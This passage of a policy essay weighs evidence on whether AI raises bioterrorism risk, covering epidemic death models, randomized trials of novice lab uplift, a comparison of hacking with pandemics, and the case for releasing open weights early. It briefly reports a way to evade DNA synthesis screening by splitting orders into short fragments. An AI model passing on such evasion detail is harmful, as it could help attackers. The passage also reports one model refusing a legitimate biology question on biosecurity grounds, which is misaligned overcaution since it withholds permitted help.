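Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, reached a lower figure with a more detailed model. The model covers individuals and very small groups who try to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. Righetti estimated how many people could make such a virus, how many of them the authorities would stop, how many would try in a given year, how often an attempt would cause an epidemic, and how many people would die.

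He compared the present risk with a future in which AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. Without new protections, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%.

| | Greenblatt | Righetti |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of an epidemic each year | Somewhat more than 0.1% | About 0.9% |
| Deaths if it happens | About 30 million | About 2.5 million |
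| Added expected deaths each year | About 100,000 | About 12,000 |

(Righetti's figures are the middle results of a simulation, so they don't multiply exactly.) Righetti thinks an epidemic is several times more likely than Greenblatt does, but expects it to kill far fewer people. Their totals are roughly similar because these differences partly offset each other, so the agreement shouldn't add much confidence to either estimate.

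Righetti's 90% range for total deaths in the AI scenario is also very wide, from 1,200 to 305,000 a year. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) reviewed the work. Their middle estimate was 8,000, compared with Righetti's 14,000, and their range was similarly wide.

Most of the added risk in Righetti's model comes from the roughly 20 million science and engineering graduates. If AI enables a further 10% of them to make a virus, 2 million more people could do it. He assumes that about one in 17 million of those able to make a virus would try in any year. If the true rate were a tenth of that, the risk from this group would also be a tenth as large. No experiment can measure this rate, but researchers can test whether AI gives that many people the skill.

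### What novices managed in the laboratory

The best test so far is a randomized trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks similar to those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

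The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three, as did 5 of the 76 without it. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without it, although the difference could be due to chance. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

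This is good evidence against the idea that the models of mid-2025 could turn almost anyone into a virologist, but weaker evidence that they gave no help, because so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. People with AI also got further through the procedures on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The result falls well short of the 10-point increase in Righetti's scenario. The trial also simplified some of the work and supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

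METR (2026) reports that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. The trial cost $1.9 million, and AI companies released four new frontier models during it. Defenders can therefore get useful evidence for much less than a small attack would cost, but the models tested may no longer be the best by the time the trial ends.

The age of the models matters a great deal here. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that bad advice from the models explained part of the failure. In the DNA assembly task, the original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials as choosing correctly. But many had ordered several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method,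 and 12 of those succeeded.

Up to 41% of the people with the right plan could carry it out. At that rate, giving all 60 the right plan would have raised the number who succeeded from 12 to about 25. That estimate is probably too high, since people who spotted the right pieces may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the old mistakes, and they expect future trials to find a larger effect. Their work is a reanalysis, though, and doesn't show what novices can do with the newer models.

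Novices already do much better with AI on biology tasks that don't involve handling physical materials. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks where a comparison was possible.

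Even a large effect in the laboratory might not raise the risk proportionally. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future trial found novices five times as likely to succeed, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. An attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid getting caught.

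### Hacking and pandemics compared

Hacking differs sharply from deliberately spreading a contagious pathogen in the four features that determine how much defenders can learn from an early attack.

| | Hacking | Spreading a contagious pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| How often small attacks occur | Every day | Hardly ever |
| How far one attack can spread | To millions of machines that share a weakness | Potentially to most of the world's people |
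| How fast a defense can arrive | Days to months for software, years for old equipment | Usually months for a new vaccine, sooner for stockpiled equipment |
| Whether the losses can be reversed | Often, if there are backups | Deaths cannot |

Small cyberattacks are so common that a defender can learn from other people's losses, as in Gordon's second example. Successful biological attacks are too rare for that. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, they are rare because the people who want to carry one out seldom have the skill and resources to do it.

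Cyberattacks and biological attacks are most alike in how far they can spread. A computer worm such as Conficker can spread faster than any biological virus, but the owners of infected machines can clean them. One software patch can also work for every customer, while each dose of a vaccine has to be made and given to a person.

Some cyberattacks do permanent harm. Shutting down hospital computers can kill patients, and a stolen secret can't be made secret again. Some biological attacks are terrible but still small enough to learn from, as the 2001 anthrax letters were, because anthrax doesn't normally pass from person to person. The objection is therefore weakest against attacks that can keep growing after the attacker has stopped, most of which are biological.

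Even with a contagious pathogen, the first attack might fail and serve as a warning. Righetti estimates that only about 20% of attempts would grow into an epidemic, so the first would probably fizzle out. This is a good point in favour of waiting. But in his AI scenario there is only about one attempt every 20 years, and investigators might mistake a failed one for a natural outbreak or miss it altogether. A 20% chance that the first attempt causes an epidemic is also very high when the epidemic might kill millions.

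### When delay could make the first attack larger

A supporter of the objection can accept all this and still argue for early release. If other developers will publish the capability anyway, and governments won't pay for defenses until people have died, then withholding a model only postpones the first attack. By then attackers will have stronger models and the attack will do more damage. An early attack would at least frighten governments into acting while the damage was still limited.

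An invented example shows when this would be right. Suppose that without early release, a strong model eventually brings a 10% chance of an attack that kills 1 million people, or 100,000 expected deaths. Publishing a weak model now leads to an attack that kills 1,000 people, and governments respond with defenses that halve the later chance. Expected deaths fall to 51,000, which is 49,000 fewer than without early release. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that the weak model leads to an epidemic that kills 1 million. This adds 50,000 expected deaths, bringing the total to 101,000, which is 1,000 more than without early release.

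The argument needs the early attack to stay small, and a weaker model doesn't guarantee that. A weaker model probably does limit the damage from hacking, because it breaks into fewer or less well-defended systems. With a contagious pathogen, it mainly reduces the number of people who can make one. Once made, the pathogen spreads just as well however much help its maker needed. Righetti uses the same death toll of 2.5 million for an epidemic with or without AI help, and raises it only if AI also helps attackers find more dangerous viruses.

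The argument also holds only if delay works for a while and then fails. If an equivalent open model will come out next month anyway, one developer's withholding achieves little, but it also can't make the first attack much larger. Delay is most dangerous if it lasts long enough for models to become much stronger and nobody prepares in the meantime.

Some evidence suggests that withholding biological help already achieves little. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) tested several models with a question about a method for removing human cells from clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while all the open models answered, some of them better than the older Opus 5. The test used a single legitimate question and one expert grader, so it is weak evidence about whether open models could help someone make a weapon.

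The claim that building defenses before an attack is politically impossible is harder to support. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. DNA screening rules have also advanced without an attack, and Mehta and Hopkins point out that they have support from both American parties.

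These efforts could still be too small. Kevin Esvelt of MIT told *Science* that an attacker could get around November's American screening policy by ordering many pieces of DNA shorter than 50 letters from different companies (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy covers new benchtop DNA machines but not those already in laboratories, which could still be misused. But a supporter of early release has to show that governments will do almost nothing more before an attack and then act quickly and well after one.

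Finally, the objection supports publishing weights only if there is no other good way to learn the lesson early. METR argues that releasing a model before a long trial has finished can be tolerable, provided misuse is unlikely and the developer can tighten the safeguards if the trial finds a problem. That argument applies to a monitored service but not to open weights, because the developer can't tighten the safeguards on copies people have already downloaded.
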